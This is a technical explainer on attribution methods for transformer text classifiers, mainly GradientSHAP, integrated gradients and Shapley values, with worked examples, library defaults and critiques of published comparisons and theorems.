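GradientSHAP uses the same straight lines as IG, so it also collects gradients at points that don't correspond to any text. Unlike IG, it uses many reference inputs and chooses points on the lines at random. Shapley values come from a rule in game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Despite its name, GradientSHAP converges to them only for a narrow class of models, which doesn't include transformers.

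### Sharing a payoff among players

Let $v(S)$ be what a group of players $S$ earns together. If player $i$ joins the group, the earnings change by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, the player's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player $i$ averages this contribution over all orders in which the $n$ players could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

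Here $N$ is the set of all players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 with no words present, 0.90 with only "wonderful", 0.60 with only "acting" and 0.95 with both. "Wonderful" raises the probability by 0.40 if it is added first and by 0.35 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.375. "Acting" raises it by 0.10 or 0.05, so its Shapley value is 0.075. The two values sum to 0.45, the total change in probability.

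Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the value of every group. A text with seven tokens has 128 groups, and one with 25 tokens has about 33.5 million. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm stays fast as the number of players grows. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values.

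### Four versions of a missing feature

A classifier can't process a text in which some embeddings simply don't exist, so researchers must decide what $v(S)$ means when features are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, distinguish several answers that researchers have used:

- Conditional expectations: average the model's output over the data that match the features in $S$. Lundberg and Lee used this definition when they proposed SHAP in 2017.
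- Baseline Shapley: take the missing features from one reference input.
- Random baseline Shapley: calculate baseline Shapley for references drawn from a dataset and average the results.
- Aumann-Shapley: move all features from the reference to the input together, in tiny steps. This is IG.

Researchers often justify using Shapley's rule by citing that it is the only one that satisfies a certain set of axioms. But the axioms apply to $v$, and each version defines $v$ differently. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models.

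Their clearest example is a model that computes $y^2$ and ignores its other feature, $x$. Nearly all the data are split evenly between (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a tiny share at (5, 5), the input to explain. The model's output is about 2.5 on average and 25 at (5, 5). In the conditional version, knowing either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the row and raises the expected output to 25. Whichever feature is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of the 22.5 difference.

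| Version | Score of $x$ (unused) | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectations | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Baseline Shapley, reference (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |
| Random baseline Shapley | 0 | 22.5 |
| Aumann-Shapley (IG), reference (1, 1) | 0 | 24 |

The same happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used only three of its ten features. The conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

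Suppose a text classifier responds to "Francisco" and ignores "San". If the two words always appear together in the data, the conditional version splits the credit equally between them, while the random baseline version gives all of it to "Francisco". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) defends both versions. It recommends the conditional version for checking whether a model has indirect access to information, such as a protected characteristic that correlates with other features. The random baseline version, which the paper calls marginal, describes what the model computes, so it is the better choice for testing faithfulness. GradientSHAP comes closest to this version.

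### From integrated gradients to expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced expected gradients to avoid having to choose a single reference. They average IG over references $x'$ drawn from a dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\right]$$

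An integral from 0 to 1 is the same as an average over a uniformly random $\alpha$. The two averages can therefore become one:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In this form, each sample needs only one reference, one point and one gradient, so estimation takes little compute. By completeness, the scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the references.

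Erion and colleagues state that expected gradients also preserve symmetry, but that holds only if the references are symmetric in the two features. Sundararajan and Najmi state this condition for the random baseline version. In the model $F = x_1 + x_2$, the two features play identical roles, and each score is the feature's value minus its average in the dataset. If both features equal 2 but their averages are 1.5 and 1.2, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8.

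GradientSHAP does not entirely remove the choice of reference, because someone still has to choose the reference dataset. For example, "wonderful" scores much lower against a set of enthusiastic reviews than against a mixed set.

In tests on synthetic data with correlated features, expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 measures, mostly by small margins (3.731 against 3.667 on the first). Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.000072, which is the chance of at least 17 heads in 18 coin tosses. This p-value assumes the measures are independent, but they are variations on a few ideas applied to the same kind of data, so it overstates the evidence. None of their main experiments used text.

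### The algorithm and its limit

GradientSHAP turns this average into a program. The source code in the Captum library works as follows:

1. Make $n$ copies of the input and add Gaussian noise to each. The default amount of noise is zero.
2. For each copy, draw a reference at random from the set that the user supplied.
3. Draw a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each copy, and blend the copy with its reference in that proportion. Every token in the text uses the same $\alpha$.
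4. Compute the gradient at the blended point and multiply it by the difference between the noisy copy and the reference.
5. Average the $n$ results.

As $n$ grows, the average converges to a fixed value. Without noise, that value is the expected gradient over the supplied references. If there is also only one reference, such as a vector of zeros, the value is plain IG, and GradientSHAP estimates it at random points instead of the evenly spaced ones IG uses.

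Even with unlimited samples, GradientSHAP's attributions can differ from the Shapley values. For $x_1 x_2^2$, with (0, 0) as the reference and (1, 1) as the input, GradientSHAP converges to the IG attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, but the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

Noise also changes the limit. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, the average of $x_2^2$ rises from 1 to $1 + s^2$, and both scores rise by the same factor. With $s = 0.5$, they converge to 0.417 and 0.833, which sum to 1.25, the average output for noisy copies of the input, instead of 1, the output for the real input.

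### When the limit is a Shapley value

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* give two assumptions under which the scores approximate SHAP values. The features are independent, and the explanation model is linear between the inputs and the references. Each assumption is used in one step of deriving the algorithm from Lundberg and Lee's definition.

The first step replaces conditional expectations with random references. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two versions are equal if the features are independent, because the present features then carry no information about the missing ones.

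The second step replaces groups of present and missing features with points on a straight line. This is justified if the model is linear, but a weaker condition is enough. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove that the two methods agree for every input and reference exactly when the model is a multilinear function plus a separate function of each feature. A multilinear function's output changes linearly with each feature when the others stay fixed. For example, $x_1 x_2 x_3$ is multilinear, but $x_1 x_2^2$ is not.

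To see why this works, take a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. For a multilinear function, the slope for feature $i$, multiplied by the distance it travels, equals its average marginal contribution when each of the other features is present with probability $\alpha$. A particular group of $k$ other features is then present, and the rest missing, with probability $\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}$. Averaging over the line gives

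$$\int_0^1 \alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{n-1-k}\,d\alpha = \frac{k!\,(n-1-k)!}{n!}$$

which is exactly the weight in Shapley's formula. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, use this integral to prove the result for simple products.

The square in $x_1 x_2^2$ makes IG differ from the Shapley value. Halfway along the line, $x_2^2$ is 0.25. If $x_2$ were instead fully present half the time and missing the other half, $x_2^2$ would average 0.5. IG therefore gives $x_1$ the average of $\alpha^2$, which is 1/3, while Shapley's rule gives it the average of $\alpha$, which is 1/2.

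Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by cutting each feature into $m$ small pieces and treating every piece as a player. In this example, the pieces of $x_1$ together receive

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}$$

This value is 0.5 for whole features, 0.417 for halves and 0.35 for tenths, and it approaches IG's 1/3 as the pieces shrink. IG therefore gives the Shapley value for infinitely small players, but researchers who remove whole words want the values for large players.

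Both versions can look reasonable on other functions. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ with a zero reference and the input (5, 1), IG gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi find IG's result slightly more principled. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the same input, they report baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5. These must be a mistake, because the formula splits the output of 1 equally, giving 0.5 to each input.

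Transformers don't meet Sun and Sundararajan's condition, because attention uses exponentials, layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation and the feed-forward networks have curved activation functions. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Feng and colleagues fitted small ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points with five or eight features, and found no very large differences between IG and baseline Shapley. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether large scores for 116 learned features of a language model predicted large effects of intervening on those features. The correlation was 0.256 for both SHAP and IG with a linear classifier on those features, and 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for IG with a small neural network. Neither experiment applied the methods to the thousands of embedding numbers that go into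 a full transformer.

Expected gradients averages over a dataset of references instead of using a single one, but it still follows a straight line from each reference to the input. Even with many references, its scores for $x_1 x_2^2$ differ in general from random baseline Shapley values. The SHAP library's documentation, however, describes IG values as "a bit different from SHAP values" and presents expected gradients as an adaptation that makes them approximate SHAP values. Chen and colleagues list 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values and do not include expected gradients, although Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee co-authored both that survey and the paper that introduced expected gradients.

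### How far off are five samples?

Captum draws five samples by default. In the $x_1 x_2^2$ example with a zero reference, each sample gives $x_2$ a score of $2\alpha^2$, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The variance of one sample is

$$\mathbb{E}[4\alpha^4] - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{4}{5} - \frac{4}{9} = \frac{16}{45}$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.596. Averaging five samples divides it by $\sqrt{5}$, giving 0.27, so an estimate of 0.40 or 0.93 would not be unusual for a true value of 0.67. The two scores should sum to 1, but their sum has a standard deviation of 0.40.

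Sampling random points is an inefficient way to calculate this average. IG gives 0.66 with the same number of gradients, using five evenly spaced points, each at the middle of its step. GradientSHAP would need about 3,600 samples to reduce its standard deviation to 0.01. Random sampling is more useful when there are many references, because running IG in full for each one would take a lot of computation.

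In this example, the error doesn't change the ranking, because every sample gives $x_2$ exactly twice as much as $x_1$. With other functions, it often does. One example is $F = x_1^3 + 0.8x_2$, with the same input and reference. This function is additive, so IG and the Shapley value both give scores of 1 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. The slope for $x_2$ is constant, but the slope for $x_1$ is close to zero near the reference and steep near the input. GradientSHAP puts the two features in the wrong order in 33% of runs with five samples, and in fewer than one run in a thousand with 200 samples.

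References drawn from a dataset add another source of error, because five samples include at most five different texts. A text that contains a strong word contributes a fifth of the average.

The small sample sizes make more sense during training. Erion and colleagues designed the method to penalise undesirable attributions while training a network, and found that one sample per example was enough because the errors average out over many training steps. When a user explains a single review, there are no training steps to average over. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for the attribution maps in their paper.

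### One name, three sets of defaults

Captum, SHAP and Interpreto's *Gradient Shap* have such different defaults that "GradientSHAP with default settings" doesn't identify a single method. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the 2/3 estimate in the $x_1 x_2^2$ example, assuming random points, a zero reference and no noise.

| Library | Samples | Standard deviation of noise | Reference inputs | Error for $x_2$ |
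|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 5 | 0 | A set from the user, preferably more than one | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 200 | 0 | A background dataset from the user | 0.04 |
| Interpreto | 10 | 0.1 | One optional value or tensor | 0.19 |

Interpreto adds the noise to the reference, according to its documentation, while Captum adds it to the input. Interpreto also reports word scores by default, taking the mean of each word's token scores. A word with three tokens that score 0.3 each gets a score of 0.3, whereas adding them would give 0.9. Long or rare words, which the tokenizer splits more often, therefore look less important than they would if the scores were added.

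Captum can return the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in output, which would let a user notice a large sampling error. A paper could report the number of samples, the noise and the references in one line.

### Blending two sentences position by position

Expected gradients suit tables and images of a fixed size better than text, because a column or pixel position means much the same thing in every example, while tokens at the same position in two reviews are usually unrelated.

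Suppose the reference for "Dull plot, but wonderful acting." is "Not a wonderful film." Leaving out BERT's special tokens, the method pairs them like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Dull | plot | , | but | wonderful | acting | . |
| Reference | Not | a | wonderful | film | . | padding | padding |

Suppose a toy classifier adds 3 for "wonderful" wherever it appears and ignores everything else. The comma in the review scores −3 because it replaces "wonderful" in the reference, and "wonderful" in the review scores +3 because it replaces a full stop. The classifier never uses commas, so the −3 reflects the reference more than the review. Over thousands of references the effect mostly disappears, since few texts have "wonderful" in third position. In an average of five samples, this one reference would still contribute −0.6 to the comma's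 score.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct for differences in text length. If most references have about 20 tokens and the review has 40, GradientSHAP compares the first half of the review mainly with words and the second half mainly with padding. Two identical words can then receive different scores because of their positions, even if the classifier ignores word order.

Adding noise to embeddings creates a separate problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for each of 768 numbers, the noise vector has a length of about $0.1\sqrt{768} = 2.8$. If the numbers in an embedding have a typical size of 0.05, the embedding has a length of only 1.4. The noisy vector would then be mostly noise and wouldn't match any word in the vocabulary. Noise works better for images, because a slightly noisy photograph still looks like a photograph. Captum and SHAP avoid this problem by default, but Interpreto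 doesn't.

### Numbers as players instead of words

The independence assumption fails for text in two ways. Words depend on each other, as "San" and "Francisco" do. The 768 numbers in a token's embedding depend on each other even more strongly, because they always appear together and one is usually enough to identify the token. GradientSHAP still treats each number as a separate feature, so the seven-token review has 5,376 players.

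Adding up the scores of a token's numbers doesn't always give the token's Shapley value. Suppose one token has a single number $a$, another has two numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the model computes $a\,b_1 b_2$, with every number going from 0 to 1. The function is multilinear, so GradientSHAP converges to the Shapley values of the three numbers, which are 1/3 each, and the second token gets 2/3. If the players are the tokens instead, each gets 1/2, because the output is zero unless both are present. So even if a transformer met Sun and Sundararajan's condition, its token scores could differ from the tokens' Shapley values. This could happen in BERT even though every token has 768 numbers, because the model may use more of them for one token than for another.

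Methods that remove whole tokens avoid this mismatch. Captum's Shapley Value Sampling draws random orders of the features, adds the features to the reference one at a time and averages the changes in output. Users can group features so that all the numbers representing a token are added in one step. For a 25-token text, 100 orders then take about 2,500 forward passes. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared explanation methods on SST-2, IMDb and AG News, a set of news articles. Shapley methods that worked on the input consistently did well, followed by gradient-based methods. This result is consistent with an advantage from treating tokens as players, but the two groups of methods also differ in other ways.

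### Replacement words that carry evidence

When the players are tokens, missing tokens still need replacements. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows how much the choice of replacements can matter, using the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels as negative. Lu's reference ranking orders the words by their contribution to "negative": "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". Shapley values based on random replacements always ranked "confusing" first and "fun" last, but usually misplaced "plot" and "but". Shapley values based on replacements that a language model chose to fit the remaining words also misplaced these two in some cases.

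Lu traces the errors to replacement words that themselves affect the prediction. The classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.03 probability of being negative, but gives "practice is fun but brief" 0.51. Compared with "practice", "plot" appears to be strong evidence against the negative label. When the last word is "vague", the probability is 0.71 with "plot" and 0.82 with "script", so "plot" again seems to count against the label.

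These comparisons describe the classifier correctly, since it does respond more negatively to "practice" than to "plot". They count as errors only relative to Lu's ranking, which Lu obtained by testing rankings proposed by researchers, using faithfulness measures that replace words with padding. Comparing a word with padding measures something different from comparing it with other words, so some disagreement between the rankings is unavoidable. Lu reports similar results when the test deletes words, so padding itself is an unlikely cause, but deletion, like padding, compares a word with nothing rather than with another word.

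Lu's solution is to give less weight to replacements that tell the classifier something about the label. The weight $\hat H$ is the entropy of the predicted classes given the replacement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 1 for a word that leaves the classifier undecided, and about 0.29 for one that gives a two-class model a probability of 0.95. For each sample, the algorithm adds

$$f(\text{with the word}) - \hat H \cdot f(\text{with the replacement})$$

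to the word's score, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class. The experiments covered five datasets, including film reviews and news posts, and used 1,000 samples. Weighting improved faithfulness for both kinds of replacement, and weighted random replacements did best overall on BERT. Unweighted random replacements beat those from the language model on three of the five datasets, so text that reads naturally isn't automatically a better reference.

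The formula applies the weight to only one of its two terms, so a word that the model ignores can get a positive score. Suppose replacing a word leaves $f$ at 0.9. The marginal contribution should be zero, but with a weight of 0.29 it becomes $0.9 - 0.26 = 0.64$. The scores also no longer sum to the change in output. They are not Shapley values, but they may still be useful for ranking words, which is what Lu's measures test.

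Agreement with people improved on only one of two datasets. On 83 film-review sentences, the rank correlation between the scores for BERT and one researcher's rankings rose from 0.097 to 0.229 with random replacements. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands, the correlation barely changed with random replacements (0.129 to 0.132) and fell from 0.165 to 0.095 with replacements from the language model.

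Lu estimated Shapley values by sampling word orders and didn't test GradientSHAP. The problem with replacements applies to both methods, since GradientSHAP also measures each word against whatever the reference contains. It may be worse for GradientSHAP in practice, because Captum uses five references by default, while Lu used 1,000 samples.

### Did GradientSHAP lose, or did its settings?

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compares IG with sequential IG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that scores agency. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. Sequential IG beat IG only on comprehensiveness for very short tweets. When the researchers grouped the texts by length, it had this advantage only on texts of up to ten tokens. The table shows the average running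 time per text on the very short tweets.

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Sequential IG | 4.655 |
| IG | 0.454 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |

Aghababaei and colleagues chose IG because it was more faithful than the two fast methods and about ten times faster than sequential IG. This is a sensible choice for their purpose, which was to explain BERTAgent with a well-tested method, but the comparison is much weaker as evidence about GradientSHAP.

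IG used 300 steps, while GradientSHAP used its "reference implementation" in Captum, with an unreported number of samples. GradientSHAP took almost exactly as long as DeepLIFT, which needs no repeated sampling along a line, and a tenth as long as IG. With 300 samples, it should have taken about as long as IG, because each GradientSHAP sample and each IG step requires one gradient computation. The running times are consistent with Captum's default of five samples, but they don't prove that this default was used.

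Aghababaei and colleagues also tried four references for IG on the same four datasets before selecting the zero vector, but they describe no such search for GradientSHAP. If GradientSHAP also used only a zero reference and no noise, its scores would converge to IG's with more samples, and the entire gap would be sampling error. If it used a set of texts as references, blending them with the input position by position could explain part of the gap, and more samples would not remove that part.

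Similar uncertainty affects the tests of discretized and sequential IG, where GradientSHAP mostly scored below IG but its results varied widely for the same type of model and dataset. Different sample counts, noise or references could explain that variation. The BERTAgent comparison would be easy to repeat with 5, 50 and 300 samples for GradientSHAP, the same numbers of steps for IG, and a zero reference for both. Any gap remaining at 300 would have to come from the few percent of error that random sampling still leaves in the estimate of the integral, so a second run in which GradientSHAP draws its references from real texts would be more interesting.

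## Can one score per token describe what a transformer does?

More samples and a better reference input can make IG and GradientSHAP more accurate, but the result is still one number per token, and some phrases don't fit that format. Take a toy classifier with two inputs, "not" and "good", each equal to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing:

$$f = \text{good} - 2 \cdot \text{not} \cdot \text{good}$$

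The model outputs 1 for "good" alone, 0 for "not" alone and −1 for "not good". If the reference input has neither word, "not" gets a score of −1 and "good" gets 0 under both IG and Shapley values. The Shapley value of "good" is 0 because it averages two effects: "good" raises the output by 1 if it is added before "not" and lowers it by 1 if it is added after.

The scores correctly sum to −1, but "good" gets a score of 0 even though removing it raises the output from −1 to 0. Removing "not" raises the output by 2, twice the size of its score. No pair of scores can both match the effects of removal and satisfy completeness, because matching scores (−1 for "good" and −2 for "not") sum to −3, while completeness requires −1. The classifier $f = -\text{not}$ gets the same two scores for the same text, although it ignores "good". A score of zero can therefore mean that a word has no effect, or that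 it has opposite effects that cancel.

### Why repeating a word breaks an additive model

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that the problem goes well beyond negation. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on its position, and adds up the weights:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

They prove that a transformer without position embeddings cannot compute such a model for texts of every length, unless the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

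The proof compares texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". In an additive model, the second copy changes the output by $w_2(\text{perfect})$. In the transformer, all copies have the same embedding and therefore the same query, key and value vectors. The softmax splits the attention equally, so each of $k$ copies gets a weight of $1/k$, and the attention output is

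$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v$$

The average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many there are. Every later step therefore receives the same input for one copy as for thirty, and the output is the same. This contradicts the additive model unless the second copy has a weight of zero.

Extra attention heads or layers don't help. Each head averages identical vectors. After the first layer, all positions still hold the same vector, which doesn't depend on the length of the text, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer. It also applies to models such as GPT-2, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because averaging fewer identical vectors gives the same result.

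Real models have position embeddings, and BERT also has a classification token, so their inputs are never identical. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of realistic size could memorise. Their reply seems too pessimistic, because a network can approximate a smooth function without memorising its values.

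The classification token gives the model a simple way to count repeated words. Suppose its exponential term in the softmax is 100 and each word's is 1. If the text is $k$ copies of "perfect", the copies together receive $k/(100+k)$ of the attention, which is 0.0099 for one copy, 0.0196 for two and 0.0291 for three. These shares are almost proportional to $k$, so later layers could turn them into something close to a sum. The theorem rules out an exact sum in a simplified transformer, but only experiments can show how close trained models come to one.

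### How additive are trained transformers?

Leemann and colleagues trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive model by design. The vocabulary had ten words, including "perfect" with a weight of 1.5, "bad" with −1 and "the" with 0. Texts averaged 15 words, and the sum of the word weights in a text determined the log odds of a positive label.

The next test used texts that repeated "perfect". Each copy should have raised the log odds by 1.5, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, whatever the number of layers. Ordinary fully connected networks learned the increase reasonably well. The Shapley value of each copy should also have been 1.5, but for BERT and GPT-2 the estimates were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

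Texts like these are a harsh test. "Perfect" made up only 5% of the training words, and after a few copies the label is almost certain, so training does little to push the model's output higher. On 10,000 new ordinary texts, an additive model with one weight per word predicted the transformer's output much better, with a mean squared error of 0.26 for a one-layer BERT and 0.45 for a twelve-layer one. The true log odds in this dataset have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs varied by a similar amount, the additive model explained more than 90% of the variation.

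In a small example, a four-layer BERT produced outputs that an additive model cannot match. Its log odds were 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect" and −2.6 for "worst". To fit these values, an additive model must give "perfect" in second position a score of zero, so it would predict −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's output was 0.0, close to the average of the two words' log odds.

### SLALOM: a value and an importance

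Leemann and colleagues propose a model that averages in the same way. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM) gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

A token's value is the output for a text that contains only that token. Its importance determines how much weight the value gets when other tokens are present. With values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" and equal importances, the prediction for "worst perfect" is −0.05. If the importance of "perfect" were higher by 1, it would get 73% of the weight and the prediction would be 1.13. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

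In principle, texts of one and two tokens are enough to calculate both scores exactly. That calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to 5,000 model outputs instead. When they removed up to ten random tokens from real texts, the most accurate version of SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network.

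The test somewhat favours SLALOM, because this version learns from copies of the same text with up to five tokens deleted, while IG uses no deletions. But LIME, which fits an additive model to the outputs for altered copies of a text, also learns from deletions and still did worse than SLALOM, so the second score probably helps.

The advantage disappears when only the ranking of tokens matters. On a test of rankings for IMDb reviews, SLALOM (with its two scores combined into one) and SHAP both averaged 0.032, where lower is better. IG averaged 0.502, only slightly better than a plain gradient at 0.537. IG took 0.02 seconds per text and the gradient took 0.01, so IG may have used very few steps. SLALOM took 3.77 seconds and SHAP took 11.56.

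SLALOM cannot represent "not good" either. Its output is a weighted average, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. In the toy classifier, "not" has a value of 0 and "good" a value of 1, so no weighted average of them is −1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### Scores as forecasts

The additivity theorem says less about IG than its title suggests, because the proof needs texts of different lengths. If every text has $n$ tokens, a transformer can be exactly additive. Suppose a single layer gives every token the same attention, and the output is the dot product of the resulting average with a fixed vector $u$:

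$$F = u \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_j v_j = \sum_j \frac{u \cdot v_j}{n}$$

With uniform attention over $n$ tokens, each token contributes $u \cdot v_j / n$, whatever the other tokens are. IG and tests that mask tokens keep $n$ fixed, but deleting a token reduces it. If $u \cdot v_j$ is 3, 1 and 2 for three tokens, the output is 2. Replacing the first token with a blank worth 0 lowers the output to 1, but deleting it lowers the output only to 1.5. Trained attention is rarely this uniform, so a transformer can be additive at a fixed length but usually isn't.

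The theorem also concerns a single set of weights for all texts, whereas IG computes new scores for each text. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict completeness, which can hold for any single text whatever the model. The theorem matters when someone reads the scores as forecasts, taking a score of 0.2 to mean that removing the token will lower the output by 0.2.

The table shows a test of this reading on the toy classifier. The third column is the reference output plus the IG scores of the words present in each text. The last column gives the outputs of the additive model with the smallest squared error over all four texts.

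| Words present | Output | Forecast from IG scores | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| not, good | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

A common measure of such forecasts is $R^2$, the share of the variation in output that they explain. The IG forecast has an $R^2$ of 0, which is no better than always predicting the average. The best additive fit has an $R^2$ of 0.5, and the other half of the variation comes from the interaction between the words.

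Something similar happens with real models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used LASSO, a form of regression, to fit additive models to the outputs for randomly masked inputs. It left SHAP out of the comparison because earlier tests had found that SHAP's $R^2$ could be below 0, much worse than LASSO's. The additive format can't be the only reason, since LASSO uses it too. Completeness forces SHAP's predictions to be exact for the full text and the fully masked one, while LASSO can be less accurate on those two in order to fit the many partially masked texts better.

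### Opposite behaviour, same score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if nothing more is known about the model, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at questions about local behaviour, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear, so the result applies to them.

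Two models of a single feature can give it the same score but respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then falls with a slope of −1 and passes through 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs change from 0 to 1, so any method that satisfies completeness gives the feature a score of +1 in both models. Yet raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A user who sees only the score and predicts a rise with probability $p$ will be right with probability $p$ for A and $1-p$ for B, which is no better than guessing without the score. The gradient at $x = 1$ is +1 for A and −1 for B, so the user can predict the direction correctly from its sign.

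The general theorem has two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously within some range around its value, and at least some of the reference data must fall outside that range. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight lines elsewhere, as ReLU networks can. Linearity extends the example to many features, because if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

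This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may behave better than model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over the models $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and report that the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Their proof assumes that the average reference is zero, which their stated conditions don't require. With $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0.8, which meets those conditions, the sign is wrong only about 2% of the time.

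Their experiments provide better evidence about typical networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well attribution methods could be used to infer whether to raise or lower a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on single pixels. None of the datasets contained text.

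For text, the theorem applies directly to small changes in a single embedding number, which hardly anyone asks about, but the same reasoning applies to replacing words. In a one-word text, the score of "wonderful" equals the effect of replacing it with the reference token, but it doesn't limit what the model could output if the word were "superb" instead.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a broader negative result in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows the models that could have produced it to a less complex set. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't restrict the function a short distance away. Gradients become informative if the model is known to have small slopes and little curvature,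 and SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees. A developer could also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for a whole region around the input.

### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question about the model and then running the model on inputs that test it. In their example, the model's output can change no faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the user can detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

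Many questions about text can be answered with relatively few model runs. One run shows whether the model still classifies a review as positive when "wonderful" is masked. Masking each word in turn would reveal that "good" matters in "not good", and masking every pair of words in a 25-word review takes only 300 more runs. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable for larger groups of words, and the user still has to choose how to remove a word.

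### Scores for pairs and phrases

Interaction methods score groups of words as well as single words. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply IG to its own scores to measure how much one feature contributes to the score of another, a method they call Integrated Hessians. Their example is a network whose output is high if exactly one of two features is on. With a zero reference, IG gives the same scores whether both features are off or both are on. Integrated Hessians distinguish the two cases by giving a negative interaction when both are on.

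*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups. The two methods divide the −1 for "not good" differently:

| Method | "good" | "not" | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The Shapley-Taylor scores match the classifier's formula exactly. Integrated Hessians detect the negative interaction but also give "not" itself a negative score, although "not" alone has no effect. Interaction scores therefore depend on the method chosen, as single-token scores do.

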